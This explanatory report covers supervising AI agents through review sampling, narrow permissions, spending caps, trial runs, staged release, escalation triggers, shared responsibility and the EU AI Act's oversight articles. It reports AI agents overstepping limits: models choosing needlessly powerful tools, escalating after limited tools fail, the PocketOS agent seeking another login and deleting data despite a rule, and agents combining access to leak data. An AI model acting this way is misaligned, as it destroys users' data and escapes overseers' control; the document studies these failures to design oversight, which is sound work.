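The supervisor's first estimate of p may be little more than a guess. The table shows how the decision changes if the true rate is ten times lower or higher.

| True defect rate | Saving per check at $500, $5,000 and $200,000 | Best decision | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $0.08, $0.80 and $32 | Review only the irreversible details and sample the rest | About $2,700 |
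| 0.2% | $0.80, $8 and $320 | Review the two expensive groups and sample the cheap one | $7,250 |
| 2% | $8, $80 and $3,200 | Review everything | $50,000 |

The irreversible details need a full review in all three cases, so the supervisor can start there without a good estimate.

The supervisor can use the sample to correct the other decisions. The share of checks that find a fault estimates p × d, so the supervisor can multiply it by L and compare the result with c, without knowing p or d separately. In the cheap group, five faults at $500 each come to $2,500, which is more than the $2,250 cost of 450 checks. The supervisor could therefore decide in advance to start reviewing the whole group if a month's sample turns up five faults. The chance of this happening in the first month is about 85% if the true fault rate is 2%, and about one in 1,000 if it is 0.2%.

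The correction takes time, and the company pays for faults in the meantime. At a fault rate of 2%, sampling the cheap group for a month would cost about $26,000 more than reviewing it in full. Spreading the checks across the month helps, because the fifth fault would then turn up after about three weeks on average.

Relaxing a review takes longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends loosening approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. This is practical for the middle group. By the rule of three, about 3,000 checks without a fault would show that reviewing everything is no longer worthwhile, and the supervisor would complete them in a little over three months. Showing the same for the irreversible group would take 120,000 clean checks, or 200 years at 50 a month. A good record therefore can't justify dropping that review,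 but a limit that reduces the loss might.

### Narrow permissions

An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. Most organisations give software and staff accounts far more access than they need, and an agent that inherits one of these accounts also inherits its unused access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one security vendor's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed.

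Agents do use more powerful tools than they need when they have them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three limited tools and three more powerful ones. Any of these tools could do the job. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar or with one that also opens email and files. Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks.

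The researchers also made the limited tools fail temporarily, for instance with a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Similarly, the PocketOS agent looked for another login when one failed. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little once tools began to fail. The newest models may show more restraint, but a supervisor shouldn't rely on it where software can enforce a limit.

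Training a model to avoid unnecessary access also helps. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) did this with a small model, and its rate of such errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They conclude that this training does not replace permission checks and sandboxes.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places to narrow an agent's access. For the retailer's migration, they could work as follows.

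- Tools: the agent sees a database tool but no email or payment tool.
- Steps: it can use the copying tool only during the copying step.
- Parameters: the copying tool accepts only the two named servers and the customer table.
- Data: the tool hides customers' addresses in the text it returns to the model.
- Delegation: any helper agent gets access only to its own part of the work.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that users with no training in security often have to write these rules. Rules that are too strict block legitimate work, and staff who face constant refusals are likely to ask for an administrator's login. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrong refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

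Narrow permissions can also fail in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies this problem across a company's agents. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read the records. If the two share a folder, the first can save customer data there and the second can email it outside the company.

### Caps, totals, trial runs, staged release and backups

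A spending cap limits the size of a loss without anyone judging each purchase. If an agent can spend $2,000 a day and someone looks at the orders every five days, it can waste at most $10,000 before a person notices. The cap has to cover all the agent's accounts together, or the agent can exceed it by splitting orders. It will sometimes block an urgent purchase, and it doesn't stop the agent from wasting money below the limit. The same kind of cap works for records changed, emails sent or hours of computing.

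Comparing totals with the approved amount, which Knight Capital failed to do, takes little effort. In the migration, the rows copied plus the rows rejected should equal 200,000, and the number rejected should be close to zero. But a correct total doesn't guarantee correct contents. If the agent had replaced the 1,400 missing customers with duplicates of other customers, the count would still be 200,000. The approved amount can also be wrong, as it was at Citigroup.

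In a trial run, the agent does the work on a copy first. A trial with 2,000 randomly chosen rows would include about 14 with bad dates, so the retailer would learn of the problem before touching the live data. The copy takes time to prepare and needs protection if it contains personal data. The agent may make different choices the next time, so the retailer should have it write a script during the trial, then run that exact script on the live database. Someone should also confirm that a tool's preview or comparison command changes nothing before relying on it, because the personal website lost its data to a command whose name suggested a comparison.

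Staged release exposes a small group to a change before everyone else. The retailer could move 2,000 customers to the new database, wait a few days and then move the others. A fault that would otherwise affect every customer would affect only 1% of them at first. The company has to run two systems in the meantime, and rare faults can go unnoticed in the first group. If a fault affects one customer in 5,000, a group of 2,000 has only a 33% chance of including anyone it affects. Staged release also depends on someone checking the results before the next stage begins.

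Backups help only if the agent can't delete them, which usually means storing them in a separate account that the agent's login can't reach. They take up storage, and someone has to test that they restore. They can't recall an email, recover a payment or make leaked data private again. A failure can also go unnoticed for longer than the backups are kept. If the retailer keeps daily backups for 30 days and notices the missing customers after 45, every backup it still has contains the same gap.

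### Writing constraints into the plan

Passi and Singh distinguish guidance, which directs how an agent works, from configuration, which sets boundaries before it starts. A sentence in a plan is only guidance, which an agent can violate. The PocketOS agent, for example, broke a written rule against destructive commands. A useful constraint therefore specifies a condition that software can check and what happens if the agent can't meet it.

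| Approved step | Step with a constraint | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the customer table | Back up the live table, restore the copy on a test server and count the rows | A program refuses to start step 3 until the restored copy has 200,000 rows |
| 3. Copy the rows | Save every rejected row in a separate table, and stop if there are more than 20 | A program counts the rejected rows and stops the copy |
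| 4. Check the copy and switch the shop's software to it | Switch only if copied and rejected rows add up to 200,000 and a person has dealt with each rejected row | A program outside the agent compares the totals |
| 5. Delete the old table | Rename the old table, keep it for 30 days and leave the deletion to the data manager | The agent's login cannot delete tables |

With these constraints, the copy would stop at the 21st bad date, and the retailer would lose an hour or two instead of 1,400 customers. The limit of 20 is still a judgement. On a nightly job, too strict a limit would stop the agent so often that staff might raise the limit without looking at the rejected rows.

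The supervisor should write constraints first for actions that are irreversible or that later steps depend on, and leave details such as batch size to the agent.

### Returning a decision to a person

Some decisions can't be settled in advance, so the plan should also state when the agent has to stop and ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent return a decision to a person if its chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what it may spend alone. The chance of success is the weak part of this rule, because an agent that has made a false assumption may still be confident. The agent that gave Prisma the live database's address, for example, presumably expected the command to work.

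Events that software can observe make better triggers.

- The agent needs a login, server or supplier that the plan doesn't name.
- A tool refuses permission, or the same step fails twice.
- The next action can't be undone.
- Spending, time or the number of changed records approaches its limit.
- Two totals that should match do not.
- The agent wants to add, skip or replace an approved step.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly combines checkpoints set in advance with reviews that the coordinating software can request when costs build up or the agent behaves unusually.

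An approval request should show the exact parameters, the reason for the action and its likely consequences. If nobody answers in time, AWS recommends that the software normally block the action. Blocking is risky if it stops the agent halfway through a change, so the plan should include points where the agent can safely wait. For example, the retailer's shop could keep using the old database until someone approves the switch.

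For routine requests, a reviewer can approve a pattern once and let later matches through. AWS advises tying each approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it easy to revoke. Permission to "copy rows from the customer table to the new server" is specific enough, but permission to "run database commands" removes human review from everything the agent does to the database.

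### Who is responsible for details nobody reviewed

When an unreviewed detail causes harm, the person who approved the plan is the easiest to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how human operators take the blame for automated systems they only partly control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

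Elish's main examples are the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that remained full. They concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports focused on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the plant's designers had given them misleading information and that its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe involved.

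The retailer's employee is in a similar position. The plan did not mention malformed rows, and the check passed. Blaming the employee would not fix the causes, which were a 1% tolerance, a login that could delete the old table, and a plan that mentioned neither.

Passi and Singh argue that the builders of agents and the organisations that deploy them should share oversight. Builders should provide records that show which actions led to a result, and controls that users understand. Deployers should give reviewers time, training and authority, and decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its credentials or make it redo the work. Before adopting an agent, they should also secure access to the supplier's logs and a right to independent review, because the supplier may be less willing to grant these after an accident. Passi and Singh base these recommendations on fieldwork and interviews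 and have not tested whether they reduce harm, but a reviewer clearly can't do much without access to the log or the power to stop the agent.

When people share responsibility, each may expect somebody else to act. At Citigroup, alerts about 284 orders reached a monitoring desk and nobody escalated them. A named approver knows the decision is theirs, and others know whom to call. But naming an approver achieves little by itself, as the approval of the postmaster's dating subscriptions showed.

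The two ideas are compatible if each person answers for the decision they made. The employee answers for whether the five steps suited the goal. Whoever set the 1% tolerance answers for that limit, and whoever issued the login answers for the access it gives. In the cost example, the manager who chose to sample 5% of the cheap details accepted about $9,000 a month in expected losses. The manager should sign for that figure when setting the rate, so that nobody blames a reviewer for a fault in the other 95%.

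### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components in certain products. An agent that moves a shop's records or buys scanners would normally not count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must do. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

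- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

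The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties partly answer a criticism in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, which argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance.

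None of these requirements applied in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Despite this exemption, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

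Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no sampling rate or acceptable defect rate. A stop button could help satisfy the article, but it would not have saved PocketOS's data, which a single instruction deleted. A company that must comply still has to decide which actions to block, which to review and which to sample.
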